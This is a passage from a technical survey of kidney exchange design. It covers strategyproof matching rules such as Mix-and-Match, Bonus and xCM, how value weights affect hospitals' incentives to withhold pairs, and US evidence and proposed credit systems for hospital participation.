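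The stricter guarantee requires the clearinghouse to choose a1-a2 and a3-b2, which gives hospital A three transplants and no reason to hide a1. The total is still four, but b1 loses the priority it would have kept under a guarantee of numbers alone. A large hospital can easily reach its guaranteed number through outside matches such as a3-b2, so a guarantee of numbers gives the clearinghouse more freedom to apply its values but also gives the hospital more opportunity to withhold.

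The stricter guarantee also requires someone to choose which patients to protect. The hospital with one B-O pair and two O-B pairs can serve either O-B patient but not both. If the hospital chooses, it will protect the lower-scored patient, because the top-profile patient will probably get a kidney anyway. Hospitals would thus use their guarantees for the patients with the lowest weights.

Some international programs protect domestic exchanges by pooling only the pairs left over after each country runs its national program. According to *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters*, Italy, Portugal and Spain do this, while the Nordic countries in the Scandiatransplant program merge their pools from the start. Under the southern European arrangement, each country can apply its own priorities to its own patients, and any common weights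 affect only the remaining pairs. The paper's simulations imply that pooling only the leftover pairs achieves roughly four-fifths of the transplants possible with a merged pool.

### Hard and open cases

Weights can also make it hard to compute the best allocation that satisfies every hospital. Gourvès, Monnot and Pascual (2013), in *Cooperation in multiorganization matching*, study organizations such as real estate agencies, each with its own buyers and sellers. Each possible sale has a value, which the buyer's and seller's organizations split in fixed shares. A central body wants the allocation with the highest total value among those that leave no organization worse off than it would be alone. At least one such allocation always exists, because each organization can keep to its internal sales. Finding the best one is NP-hard, even with two organizations.

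The proof turns the task into the puzzle of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. With the list 1, 2, 3, organization 2 can give up an internal sale worth 18 so that the two organizations can make two joint sales worth 10 each. The total rises by 2, but organization 2 loses 8 and organization 1 gains 10. To compensate organization 2, the central body can replace some of organization 1's internal sales with joint ones. For each number n on the list, one such replacement moves 3n from organization 1 to organization 2 without changing the total. The compensation must be between 8 and 10 so that neither organization loses overall. It must also be a multiple of 3, so it has to be 9, and the chosen numbers must add up to 3, half the sum of the list. This is easy with three numbers, but no known method solves every long list of large numbers quickly.

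The difficulty disappears if every sale is worth either 0 or 1, because the central body can then start from the internal sales and add more along alternating paths, as in two-way kidney exchange with equal weights.

Gourvès and colleagues also give a quick approximate method. The central body multiplies the value of every joint sale by the smaller of the two shares and then maximizes the total. If the shares are equal, joint sales count at half their value. No organization does worse than it would alone, and the total value is at least half of the maximum. The method resembles giving extra points to internal exchanges, but its discount is large enough to provide a guarantee. It depends on each organization getting a fixed share of every sale. If hospital A valued its patients by their survey scores and a1 also had the bottom score, its share of the b1-a1 swap would be 0.003 out of 1.003,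 and the method would guarantee almost nothing.

*The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* summarizes this work as showing that it is NP-hard to decide individual rationality in weighted matching. More precisely, it is hard to find the best individually rational allocation, but easy to check whether a given allocation is individually rational.

This hardness doesn't extend to two-way exchange if the weights belong to patients and hospitals care only about how many of their patients get transplants. Weighted matroid intersection, a standard technique, can then quickly find the highest-value set of patients that has the largest possible size and gives every hospital its guaranteed number of transplants. So such an exchange can put individual rationality ahead of value without making the computation impractical.

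*The NTU Partitioned Matching Game* covers programs with a small, fixed number of countries that judge allocations by how many transplants they get. An algorithm can quickly find the lowest-cost allocation that no group of countries would want to leave together, and a program could set the costs to reflect its values. Countries could still gain by withholding some of their pairs. Other goals become harder once matches have weights. *Partitioned Matching Games for International Kidney Exchange* (2023) studies programs that try to bring each country close to a target. When all matches have equal weight, an algorithm can quickly find which of the largest allocations comes closest to the targets, but when weights differ, finding which of the highest-value allocations comes closest is NP-hard even for two countries.

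Much less is known about strategyproof rules with weights. In 2010, Ashlagi and colleagues listed weights as a natural extension of their model but left it open. The closest later theorems concern somewhat different problems. *On the Manipulability of Maximum Vertex-Weighted Bipartite b-matching Mechanisms* (Auricchio and Zhang, 2023) studies workers who can hide which tasks they are able to do. Unlike a hospital, which can arrange swaps among the pairs it hides, these workers can't assign themselves the hidden tasks. Barkel and colleagues describe work by Carvalho and others showing that, when hospitals may withhold pairs, some equilibrium achieves the highest total welfare, usually measured by transplants or summed match weights. The three-pair pool rules out a similar result for patient scores if hospitals count transplants, because hospital A would always abandon the highest-value allocation.

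The same pool also limits what a strategyproof rule can achieve. Suppose a1 and a2 each have a score of 1 and b1 has a score of R > 1. A strategyproof rule must be individually rational, so even a randomized one must always choose a1-a2. This gives a total value of 2, while the best possible total is R + 1, which is (R + 1)/2 times as large. If scores can differ without limit, no strategyproof rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total value.

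If all scores lie between 1 and R, a designer can still guarantee a share of the largest possible total value by ignoring the scores. The randomized rule by Ashlagi and colleagues achieves, on average, at least half the largest possible number of transplants. Each transplant is worth between 1 and R, so the ratio of the largest possible total value to the rule's average total value is at most 2R. The best possible ratio for two-way exchange therefore lies between (R + 1)/2 and 2R. With the original survey scores, R is over 300 and the lower limit is above 150. With the evenly spaced scores, the lower limit is about 1.004, although b1 loses the kidney in the same way.

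## Matching rules that make full reporting safe

Mix-and-Match, a strategyproof rule by Ashlagi and colleagues, guarantees half of the largest possible number of transplants. Later rules lose fewer transplants but offer weaker protection against underreporting. Nearly all the theorems behind these rules treat every transplant as equally valuable. The comments below on adding value weights are deductions from those proofs or from small examples, not published results.

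### Mix-and-Match

Mix-and-Match uses only two-way swaps and has four steps:

1. Flip a coin for each hospital to put it on one of two sides.
2. Rule out every swap between two different hospitals on the same side.
3. Keep only the allocations that make as many internal swaps at each hospital as that hospital could make alone.
4. From these, choose one with the most swaps in total. Break ties in favor of the hospitals on the first side, in a fixed order, and then those on the second.

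In the seven-pair example, hospital A owns v1, v4, v5 and v6, and hospital B owns v2, v3 and v7. If the coins put the hospitals on opposite sides, the rule must include v2-v3 for hospital B and either v4-v5 or v5-v6 for hospital A. Choosing v4-v5 leaves v6 free to swap with v7, so each hospital gets three transplants. If the coins put both hospitals on the same side, only internal swaps take place and each hospital gets two. The rule averages five transplants out of a possible six.

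Hospital A could gain under other rules by hiding v5 and v6. Under these rules, if the hospitals are on opposite sides, the v2-v3 swap goes ahead regardless, so v1 and v4 have nobody to swap with and Hospital A gets two transplants instead of three.

With three or more hospitals, the rule needs the two sides to be strategyproof, even though they rule out many swaps. Ashlagi and colleagues show this with an example of ten pairs in a row.

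```
v1 -- v2 -- v3 -- v4 -- v5 -- v6 -- v7 -- v8 -- v9 -- v10
B     C     A     B     B     B     B     A     C     B
```

Suppose the rule allows swaps between any two hospitals and breaks ties in favor of hospital A. It must make two internal swaps at hospital B, v4-v5 and v6-v7. It then adds v2-v3 and v8-v9, which include both of A's pairs, and leaves out B's other two pairs, v1 and v10. B gets four transplants. If B hides v5 and v6, its reported pairs can no longer swap with each other, and the rule matches all eight remaining pairs through v1-v2, v3-v4, v7-v8 and v9-v10. B then swaps v5 with v6 internally and gets six transplants in total.

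With only two sides, at least two of the three hospitals must be on the same side. That rules out either the A-C swaps that left out B's pairs or some of the swaps B needs to gain.

The general proof compares the allocation when a hospital reports all its pairs with the allocation when it hides some, including any internal swaps it makes afterward. Honest swaps are those in the first allocation, and hiding swaps are those in the second. Combining the two allocations and removing the swaps they share leaves cycles and paths that alternate between honest and hiding swaps. Both allocations serve every pair on a cycle, so any difference in which pairs they serve comes from the paths.

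Every other hospital has its maximum number of internal swaps in both allocations, so a path that enters one of them by a hiding swap and leaves must leave by an honest swap, and vice versa. Each swap between hospitals crosses from one side to the other. A path that leaves the first hospital by a hiding swap can therefore return only by an honest one, and the round trip gives the hospital one transplant in each allocation. Hiding can gain the hospital a transplant only at the two ends of a path, so it gains at most two from outside swaps. If the hospital loses an internal swap by hiding, it loses two transplants and at best breaks even. If it loses none, a gain would mean that the rule had missed a larger allocation or broken a tie incorrectly.

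The guarantee of one half follows from a short calculation. Suppose the largest allocation has I internal swaps and C swaps between hospitals. We can change it into one with the maximum number of internal swaps, I′, and some number of outside swaps, C′. Each internal swap we add displaces at most two outside swaps, so I′ + C′/2 is at least I + C/2. The coins allow each outside swap with probability one half, so

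$$\mathbb{E}[\text{swaps made}] \;\ge\; I' + \tfrac{1}{2}C' \;\ge\; I + \tfrac{1}{2}C \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}(I + C).$$

Losing half the transplants would be hard to accept in practice. Ashlagi and colleagues guessed that the average loss in a large pool would be only a few percent, but they expected trouble convincing hospitals that refusing swaps with half of the other hospitals helps their patients.

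The coin flips also make each hospital's results vary widely. *Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* gives the example of two hospitals that can make many swaps with each other but none internally. Half the time all their patients receive kidneys, and half the time none do. The paper proposes running Mix-and-Match twice, recombining the two allocations into two new ones in which each hospital's totals differ by at most two, and picking one of these at random. Repeating this process reduces the variance of each hospital's total to just over 2 without changing its average.

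The same paper also describes a version without randomness, in which a hospital can gain at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ transplants by hiding pairs, where m is the number of hospitals. With 20 hospitals the limit is 10 transplants, which gives no protection if each hospital has only 10 pairs.

For two hospitals, Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and Procaccia found a better rule, which is randomized and strategyproof and has an expected ratio of 3/2, according to *Low-Risk Mechanisms*. Ashlagi and colleagues had proposed a simpler rule with a ratio of 4/3, and they conjectured that it was strategyproof but could not prove it. Their rule flips a coin between Mix-and-Match with the hospitals on opposite sides and a largest allocation with as many internal swaps as possible. In the seven-pair example, hospital A expects three transplants under this rule whether or not it hides v5 and v6.

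### Adding scores to Mix-and-Match

Mix-and-Match counts transplants equally in its third and fourth steps. The proof depends on this, because an internal swap offsets the loss of two outside transplants only if every transplant counts the same.

Value weights are safe as a last tie-break, after the fixed order of hospitals. Each hospital gets the same number of transplants in every allocation still tied at that point, and the proof works for any of these allocations. The weights can therefore determine which of a hospital's patients receive kidneys, but not which hospital gets an extra transplant.

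Placing the scores before the order of hospitals would make hiding worthwhile again. Consider five pairs in a row.

```
a1 --- a2 --- a3 --- b1 --- c1
A      A      A      B      C
```

Suppose pairs a2 and b1 each have a type A patient and a type O donor, and the other pairs each have a type O patient and a type A donor. Pair a3 has a score of 1.000, c1 has 0.236 and a1 has 0.103, and the coin flips put hospitals A and C on one side and B on the other. Only four patients can receive kidneys. If scores break the tie, the rule leaves out a1 and makes the swaps a2-a3 and b1-c1, so hospital A gets two transplants. If hospital A hides a1 and a2, b1 can swap with either a3 or c1, and the rule picks a3 because its score is higher. Hospital A then swaps a1 with a2 itself and gets three transplants in total.

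The coins fall this way a quarter of the time, and otherwise hiding makes no difference to hospital A. Hiding therefore gains A a quarter of a transplant on average, with no risk. Under the original rule, the order of hospitals determines the choice between A and C whatever A hides, and scores can only determine the choice between a1 and a3.

### The Bonus mechanism

Ashlagi and Roth accepted weaker protection in return for a much smaller loss. Their Bonus mechanism makes full reporting an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium in large pools. Pairs that seek the blood type they offer swap with one another, and A-B pairs swap with B-A pairs. The harder decision is which underdemanded pairs get the scarce donors. For O-A pairs, the mechanism works as follows:

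1. Divide the hospitals into two halves. A-O pairs in each half will swap with O-A pairs in the other half, so the number of A-O pairs in one half is the number of places for O-A pairs in the other.
2. Reserve enough places for each hospital to cover the O-A pairs that it could match internally.
3. Put a ball in a bucket for every O-A pair that a hospital reported, including those with reserved places. Draw balls until the places run out. Each ball gives its hospital a place for another O-A pair, if it has one left.

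The bonus comes from the balls for pairs that already have a place. Take the earlier hospital with one A-O pair that can swap with either of two O-A pairs. Under the simple guarantee, it expected 2 + p transplants from reporting everything and 2 + 2p(1 − p) from hiding the A-O pair. The Bonus mechanism reserves one place for the hospital and gives it two balls, either of which can win a place for the remaining O-A pair. If each ball wins with probability p, reporting yields

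$$2 + 1 - (1-p)^2 = 2 + 2p - p^2,$$

which is p² more than hiding. With p = 0.1, the hospital expects 2.19 transplants if it reports everything and 2.18 if it hides its O donor.

Ashlagi and Roth prove that the most a hospital can expect to gain by hiding pairs approaches zero as the number of hospitals grows. The loss from AB-O pairs is about 1 percent, the same as under individual rationality. The theorem requires that no hospital be too large. On average, each hospital must be able to match fewer of its own O-A pairs internally than it has A-O pairs, and similarly for the other underdemanded types. In their simulations, hospitals with up to at least 30 pairs met this condition.

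With few hospitals, the bonus may not be enough to make full reporting the better choice. Toulis and Parkes point out that hiding an internal swap also frees a reserved place, which then goes into the lottery. In their example, the same kind of hospital competes with four other O-A pairs for two places. If it reports everything, one place is reserved for it and it has two of the six balls for the other, so it expects 2⅓ transplants. If it swaps its A-O pair with one of its O-A pairs internally, it has one of five balls for two places and expects 2⅖. As more hospitals join and the lottery grows, one extra place matters less.

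In their simulations, a hospital still gained 0.2 transplants by withholding when there were 24 hospitals with 10 pairs each, and 0.1 when there were 30 hospitals with 8 pairs each. These results conflict with simulations by Ashlagi and Roth. Toulis and Parkes could not explain the difference because they did not have access to the other program's code. But their worked example, which doesn't depend on either program, shows that the weakness exists in small pools.

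The lottery is the step that treats transplants as equal, since each pair adds one ball. Scores can decide which of a hospital's patients fills a place it has won in the lottery, and they can also change the number of balls. Suppose the balls for the hospital's two O-A patients win with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Reporting everything yields 2 + p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ transplants and hiding the O donor yields 2 + p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, so reporting is still better, now by p₁p₂.

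Full reporting loses its advantage if lower-scored patients have no chance of a match. If a top-profile patient has a probability of 8/9 and the other has zero, the hospital expects 2.89 transplants whether it hides patients or reports them all. This removes the gain of up to 0.89 transplants that it could get from hiding under a simple guarantee, but a small effect such as the freed place could still make hiding the better choice. Graded chances are therefore safer than a strict ranking.

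This protection makes the allocation less fair. When the top-profile patient's ball wins, the hospital can serve both of its O-A patients, so a lower-scored patient may receive a kidney ahead of top-profile patients at other hospitals. The published theorem does not cover unequal balls, and extending it would require at least that a patient's score be unrelated to how hard the patient is to match.

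### xCM and the sharing of shortages

Toulis and Parkes designed their mechanism, xCM, for fewer and larger hospitals. A large hospital can match most of its overdemanded pairs internally, so pooling those pairs adds little. It gains more from pooling reciprocal pairs, meaning A-B and B-A pairs. These types are equally common on average, but a single hospital usually has a surplus of one. If it has N reciprocal pairs, it can expect a surplus of about

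$$\sqrt{2N/\pi}.$$

In their model, a hospital with 100 incompatible pairs has about 18 reciprocal pairs and would leave 3.4 of them unmatched if it matched them on its own. Ten such hospitals matching together would leave about 10.7 unmatched, or 1.1 each, because one hospital's extra A-B pairs can swap with another's extra B-A pairs.

The basic version of xCM uses two-way swaps. It first pools the pairs that seek the type they offer, such as A-A pairs, and guarantees each hospital at least as many matches as it could make alone. It then pools the reciprocal pairs. Next, it matches each hospital's remaining pairs internally, which uses most of the O donors. Finally, it pools whatever is left.

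Fairness between hospitals matters most in the second step, when the pool has more pairs of one reciprocal type than the other. Each hospital gets credit for the A-B and B-A pairs it can balance itself. If A-B pairs are in surplus, the mechanism then hands out the remaining places in rounds, giving one to each hospital that still has unserved A-B pairs, and draws lots when too few places are left for a full round. If three hospitals have surpluses of 1, 3 and 5 pairs and there are six places, they receive 1, 2.5 and 2.5 places on average.

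A hospital can't increase its share by appearing needier, because the limit on its share depends only on the other hospitals' surpluses and the number of places. Suppose a hospital has five A-B pairs and three B-A pairs, and its share is one surplus place. If it reports all eight pairs, four of its A-B patients receive kidneys. If it hides a B-A pair, the mechanism matches only three of its A-B patients. The hospital can then match the hidden pair with a fourth A-B pair itself, so it gains nothing by hiding it.

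Toulis and Parkes prove that if the other hospitals report fully, no hospital can gain by hiding pairs, even if it knows which pairs the others have. The total number of transplants is also the largest possible with two-way swaps. Both results require enough compatible patients and donors that blood type is the only real obstacle to a match. In simulations where every patient was incompatible with 20 percent of donors, four hospitals with about 25 pairs each came close to meeting this condition.

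An extended version also allows three-way cycles. It treats a B-O pair and an O-A pair at the same hospital as a single B-A pair, because together they need a B kidney and offer an A kidney. With six hospitals of 12 pairs each, too few for the theorem to apply, a hospital that withheld its internal matches raised its average from 6.29 to 6.41 transplants. With two-way swaps alone, withholding lowered the average slightly, from 5.85 to 5.81.

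The sharing step treats all of a hospital's surplus pairs as interchangeable. Value weights can decide which patients fill the hospital's places, but they can't safely decide how many places it gets. If the weights also set the number of places, a hospital could repeat the five-pair trick by swapping its low-scored patient internally and sending only its high-scored patient to compete.

xCM also leaves little room for values among underdemanded pairs, where they matter most, because most of those patients depend on overdemanded pairs at their own hospital. A top-profile O patient at a hospital without O donors may therefore keep waiting while a lower-scored O patient at another hospital receives a kidney.

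### Long chains

Neither Bonus nor xCM uses chains. In *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model*, Blum and Gölz (2021) study how to choose one long chain, starting from a non-directed donor, when hospitals can hide pairs. They note that short cycles appear to be enough in theoretical models with many compatibilities, but real exchanges serve substantially more patients when they use long chains.

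Hospitals' interests can easily conflict. Suppose a non-directed donor comes to hospital A and starts a chain that serves 10 patients there. The chain can then serve either 10 more patients at A or 20 at hospital B. The longest chain serves 30 patients, but only 10 of them are at A, which could have served 20 by keeping the donor to itself. Any rule here must either give up a third of the transplants or give A a reason to stay out of the exchange.

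Blum and Gölz show that a few extra compatibilities largely resolve such conflicts. In their semi-random model, the compatibility graph can have any structure, but each possible arrow between hospitals is also added with a small probability p. Their matching rule first picks chain segments within each hospital that together serve as many of its patients as possible. It then orders the segments so that consecutive ones belong to different hospitals, and joins them.

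The rule joins two segments with an arrow from one of the last s donors in the first to one of the first s patients in the second. There are s² possible arrows, and the chance that none exists is at most (1 − p) raised to the power s². If p is 0.01 and s is 20, this bound is about 2 percent. Each join can leave out up to 2s patients, or 40 in this case, so the segments must be much longer than that.

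Hiding pairs rarely helps because a hospital's total depends mainly on the length of its own segments. Blum and Gölz prove that, in large pools, the chain is almost certain to be nearly as long as the longest one that serves an average of at least s patients per visit to a hospital. Hiding pairs, or breaking off the chain to continue it internally, can increase a hospital's total by only a vanishing fraction. No rule with this protection can always match the longest possible chain, which may visit a hospital many times and serve just one patient each time.

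A hospital that enrolls 10 pairs a month could not supply segments of the required length. Blum and Gölz do not claim that their rule is ready for practice, and they list typical pool sizes among the open questions.

The rule depends on counting patients equally when it chooses the internal segments. If it chose them by total score, a hospital could hide a few high-scored patients to make it choose a longer segment. Scores can safely break ties between segments of equal length. The program could also give scores more influence at a small risk, by choosing the highest-valued segments among those that serve at least 99 percent of the maximum for a hospital. Hiding pairs could then gain that hospital only about 1 percent more.

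### Extra donors to hold an exchange together

Even if no single hospital wants to leave an exchange, several might leave together. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (Csáji and Nguyen, 2026) looks for allocations in the weak core, meaning that no group of hospitals could break away and give every member more transplants.

Sometimes no such allocation exists. In one of their examples, any allocation leaves at least five patients unserved across three hospitals, but any two hospitals could withdraw together and have only two unserved patients between them. If the five are split 2, 2 and 1, the first two hospitals can withdraw and have one unserved patient each. Every other split fails too. One additional non-directed donor can reduce the five to four, split 2, 1 and 1. Two hospitals could then both do better by withdrawing only if they had at most one unserved patient between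 them, but the minimum is two.

Csáji and Nguyen therefore propose that the program keep a small reserve of non-directed donors who register with it directly. A group that leaves can't take these donors along. Credits carried over to later rounds could also compensate hospitals, but extra donors do so immediately.

In the worst case, the number of extra donors needed grows in proportion to the pool's size, even with just three hospitals. In random pools with a fixed number of patient-donor types, it grows only logarithmically. In simulations, 1,439 of 1,440 pools had a weak-core allocation that achieved the maximum number of transplants without extra donors.

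Real programs may still choose a different allocation. Csáji and Nguyen simulated a typical list of priorities, including the number of transplants, shorter cycles and hard-to-match patients. In some settings, a group of hospitals had reason to leave in up to 35 percent of pools. Adding at most three donors removed that reason without changing the order of priorities.

This approach leaves the most room for value weights. The program counts transplants equally only when it checks whether hospitals would gain by leaving, so its own objective can include any weights. In the pool where b1 and a2 compete to swap with a1, the program can choose the higher-scored b1 and use an extra O donor for a2. Hospital A then gets the two transplants it could have arranged alone, and b1 keeps its priority. This uses up a donor who could have started a chain elsewhere. Csáji and Nguyen estimate that only 300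 to 400 non-directed donors come forward in the United States each year.

The weak core doesn't stop hospitals from hiding some of their pairs while staying in the exchange. In the seven-pair example, an allocation with three transplants for each hospital is in the weak core, because neither hospital could do better alone and no allocation gives both of them more. If the clearinghouse always maximizes the number of transplants, hospital A can still get four transplants by hiding v5 and v6.

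### Sparse pools and highly sensitized patients

The theorems for Bonus and xCM assume that patients who can accept a donor's blood type are usually compatible with that donor. This is wrong for highly sensitized patients, whose antibodies rule out most donors.

Toulis and Parkes tested the problem with a mix of patients in which 70 percent were incompatible with 5 percent of donors, 20 percent with 45 percent, and 10 percent with 90 percent. With this mix, a single hospital needed about 130 pairs to come close to meeting one of the conditions for their theorem. The table shows their results for six hospitals with 12 pairs each, as a share of the largest possible total.

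| Rule and behavior | Two-way, equal sensitivity | Two-way, mixed sensitivity | Up to three-way, equal sensitivity | Up to three-way, mixed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCM, all report fully | 99.1% | 97.6% | 95.1% | 88.7% |
| Random largest allocation, all withhold | 94.3% | 94.6% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Bonus, all withhold | 93.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 74.1% |

With two-way swaps, xCM still discourages withholding even though its assumptions fail. A hospital that withheld pairs in the mixed pool served about 1 percent fewer patients than if it had reported them. With three-way cycles, a hospital that withheld pairs served about 2 percent more patients, a difference within the margin of error. But in that case xCM produced no more transplants in total than a simple maximizing rule under which every hospital withholds its internal matches.

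Bonus did much worse in mixed pools. It allows each type of pair to swap only with certain other types and has no final step to match pairs left unmatched. An A-O pair that can't find a compatible O-A pair goes unmatched, even if it could have swapped with an A-A pair. Adding such a step would be an obvious improvement to test. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because Ashlagi and Roth designed Bonus for many more than six hospitals.

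Mix-and-Match avoids the objection because its proof holds for any compatibility graph. But it probably misses the largest share of possible swaps in sparse pools. In a dense pool, a pair barred from swapping with one hospital can usually find a partner at another. Suppose instead that there are ten hospitals of equal size, each pair has only one possible partner, and a tenth of these partners are at the pair's own hospital. The rule then makes all the internal swaps and half the others, which is 0.1 + 0.9/2, or 55 percent, of the maximum.

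Csáji and Nguyen's logarithmic bound also weakens in sparse pools, because it depends on the smallest positive chance of compatibility between two types of pairs. Their simulations are more reassuring because they used realistic patient data and generated the extra donors at random instead of choosing convenient ones.

Value weights make sparse pools harder to handle because programs such as the US national one give large bonuses to highly sensitized patients. Under Bonus or xCM, a hospital might be given a place for such a patient but find no compatible donor. If the program first checks which patients it can match, individual compatibilities affect the hospital's total again, and the hospital may gain by hiding a pair.

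Donors who register directly with the program offer a partial solution. The program can first give each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone, then use these donors for the highest-scored patients still waiting. This doesn't reduce the number of transplants any hospital is guaranteed. But a hospital could still game the allocation of these kidneys by swapping its low-scored patients internally and leaving a high-scored one for the program to serve.

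## How much US hospitals withhold, and rewards for stopping

Theory and simulations explain why a hospital might keep its easy pairs. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, looked for evidence that hospitals do this in records of every American kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014. They added data from the three largest multi-hospital platforms: the National Kidney Registry (NKR), the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation (APD), and the national pilot run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the OPTN's contractor. The records had no names, so the researchers linked transplants by date, hospital, blood type, sex and tissue type. They matched about 94 percent of the platforms' transplants to the national data.

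### Exchanges inside single hospitals

Of all exchange transplants in those years, 62 percent took place within a single hospital and outside the three platforms. That figure alone doesn't prove waste, because some internal swaps produce as many transplants as a platform would have. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at where the scarce O kidneys went, since giving an O kidney to an A patient usually deprives an O patient of a transplant.

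In NKR exchanges, 6.5 percent of O donors gave to patients of another blood type, compared with 22.8 percent in hospitals' internal exchanges. Such a match can be justified, because an O donor may be the only compatible donor for a patient with antibodies against almost everyone else. Patients like this accounted for about half of NKR's cases but almost none of the hospitals'. If hospitals had used O donors as carefully as NKR did, they would have produced about 250 more transplants over the seven years.

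The pairs that reached NKR were also hard to match. About 59 percent of their patients had type O blood but only 32 percent of their donors did, and only 14 percent of the pairs were overdemanded. Patients who received a kidney through NKR had antibodies against 35 percent of donors on average, compared with 18 percent for patients in internal exchanges.

This evidence is consistent with hospitals keeping their easy-to-match pairs, but it is indirect. Agarwal and colleagues had no list of the pairs available to each hospital, so they could not count the withheld ones. *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism* (Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2013 conference talk on the national pilot for the stronger claim that most hospitals hid every pair they could match internally.

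### Transplants lost each year

To estimate the loss, Agarwal and colleagues simulated NKR day by day to build a production function, which gives the number of transplants a platform can produce from a given yearly inflow of patients and donors. Pairs arrived and left at the rates in NKR's records, and the program used NKR's matching method with cycles of up to three pairs. The simulation came closest to the real results when each proposed transplant went through two checks, each lasting two weeks with a one-in-five chance of failure.

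| Program | Donors per year | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital | 9 | 0.16 |
| Hospital at the 90th percentile | 27 | 0.29 |
| Methodist Hospital, San Antonio (the largest) | 109 | 0.42 |
| NKR | about 530 | 0.51 |
| A platform twice NKR's size | about 1,070 | 0.55 |

The hospital sizes are estimated from the number of internal exchanges each hospital performed. By these estimates, the median hospital would gain about three transplants a year if its nine donors were as productive as NKR's. Across all hospitals, these lost transplants total about 500 a year, at a time when exchanges were producing about 800.

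This total assumes that hospitals performing internal exchanges work in isolation and have patients and donors like NKR's. A more cautious count includes only two groups. Hospitals outside NKR lost about 144 transplants a year, even if those in UNOS or APD were as efficient as these platforms. The 17 members that used NKR least lost another 103. Agarwal and colleagues take 240 as their conservative estimate.

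Between 23 and 38 percent of the transplants possible with full pooling did not happen, compared with roughly 10 percent in the simulations by Ashlagi and Roth. The simulated hospitals had about ten pairs at once and sent all their leftover pairs to the clearinghouse, while many real hospitals see nine donors in a year and never join a platform. The market has also grown since 2014, to about 1,500 exchange transplants a year, so the older totals may not reflect current losses.

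### Two reasons to stay out

Agarwal and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. One is that a hospital's reward for submitting a pair is a chance of a kidney for that pair's patient, however many other transplants the pair makes possible. In the simulation, that reward can differ widely from the number of transplants the pair adds.

| Submission | Chance of a match | Transplants added to the total |
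|---|---|---|
| Non-directed O donor | 0.93 | 1.74 |
| Overdemanded pair, few antibodies | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Underdemanded pair, few antibodies | 0.36 | 0.05 |

A hospital with two overdemanded pairs that can swap with each other gets two transplants by matching them itself. If it submits them to the platform, it expects only 1.6, although the platform's total would rise by about 2.7.

The other cause is that hospitals pay most of the costs of taking part but receive little of the benefit. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that a transplant is worth $1.1 million to society, mostly in better health and savings on dialysis. A hospital earns $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue per transplant, and much less in profit. If it values a transplant at $50,000 and submitting a pair costs $10,000 in fees, tests and staff time, that cost is a fifth of the transplant's value to the hospital but less than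 a hundredth of its value to society.

The pattern of participation suggests that both causes matter. Among NKR members, larger hospitals arranged a greater share of their exchanges outside NKR, as expected given that they had more internal swaps to keep. But only about 30 percent of hospitals performing 50 kidney transplants a year used NKR at all, compared with 80 percent of those performing 250. Fixed costs of joining would explain this gap, but poor rewards don't, since small hospitals had the fewest internal options and the most to gain from joining.

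Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much of the loss the platforms' rewards could cause on their own. The estimate depends on the elasticity, which is how strongly hospitals respond to rewards. With an elasticity of 2, a reward 1 percent larger brings in 2 percent more pairs. For elasticities between 2 and 6, poor rewards account for 55 to 120 lost transplants a year. The upper figure is only half of the conservative total of 240, so the costs that hospitals bear probably account for much of the rest. Agarwal and colleagues assumed these elasticities because the data were not good enough to estimate them. If hospitals responded much more strongly, poor rewards could explain more of the loss.

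### Points for what a pair adds

A platform can fix poor rewards by crediting a hospital with each pair's marginal contribution, the number of transplants the pair adds to the platform's total. Agarwal and colleagues prove that these rewards are the best for hospitals as a group once a platform is so large that doubling its inflow doubles its transplants. NKR was close enough to this size that the necessary correction to these rewards was about 0.0002 of a transplant per submission.

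Money is illegal, so the platform would keep a points account for each hospital. A transplant for one of the hospital's patients costs one point. A pair earns points only when its patient receives a kidney, because paying at registration would encourage hospitals to submit sham entries. To make up for pairs that never match, the platform divides the marginal contribution by the chance of a match:

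$$\text{net points at transplant} = \frac{\text{marginal contribution}}{\text{chance of a match}} - 1.$$

A hospital gains about 0.68 points (1.34/0.80 − 1) for each overdemanded pair and loses about 0.86 points (1 − 0.05/0.36) for each underdemanded pair.

The hospital with two overdemanded pairs now expects to earn 2.68 points by submitting them. It spends an average of 1.6 points on the two patients and has 1.08 left for others. In the long run, it gets 2.68 transplants instead of the two it could arrange alone.

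Under the points system, hospitals can still do better by keeping some pairs. Suppose a hospital has an A-O pair and an O-A pair that can swap internally. Submitting both earns 1.34 + 0.05 = 1.39 points, while a successful internal swap yields two transplants. The hospital therefore keeps the pairs, which raises the total number of transplants. But its O-A patient receives an O kidney without competing against patients with higher scores elsewhere. Points based on transplant numbers can prevent wasteful internal exchanges and still allow many that bypass the value weights.

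The platform also has to decide how far into debt a hospital may go. Agarwal and colleagues suggest a minimum balance, and point out that a strict one gives stronger incentives but may block useful matches. They think the law on organ sales might need clarifying before a platform introduces points.

### Credits for the number of pairs reported

Hajaj and colleagues base their credit mechanism on how many pairs a hospital reports, whatever their type. The clearinghouse knows that hospital i receives k_i new pairs per round on average. If the hospital reports r_i pairs, its balance changes by

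$$4k_i\,(r_i - k_i).$$

A hospital that averages five pairs gains 40 credits if it reports seven and loses 40 if it reports three.

The clearinghouse then finds the largest possible number of transplants and goes through the hospitals in random order. For each one, it calculates the most and the fewest transplants the hospital could get without reducing the total or changing what earlier hospitals were promised. A hospital with a credit balance of zero or more gets the higher number and loses the difference in credits. A hospital with a negative balance gets the lower number and gains the difference in credits.

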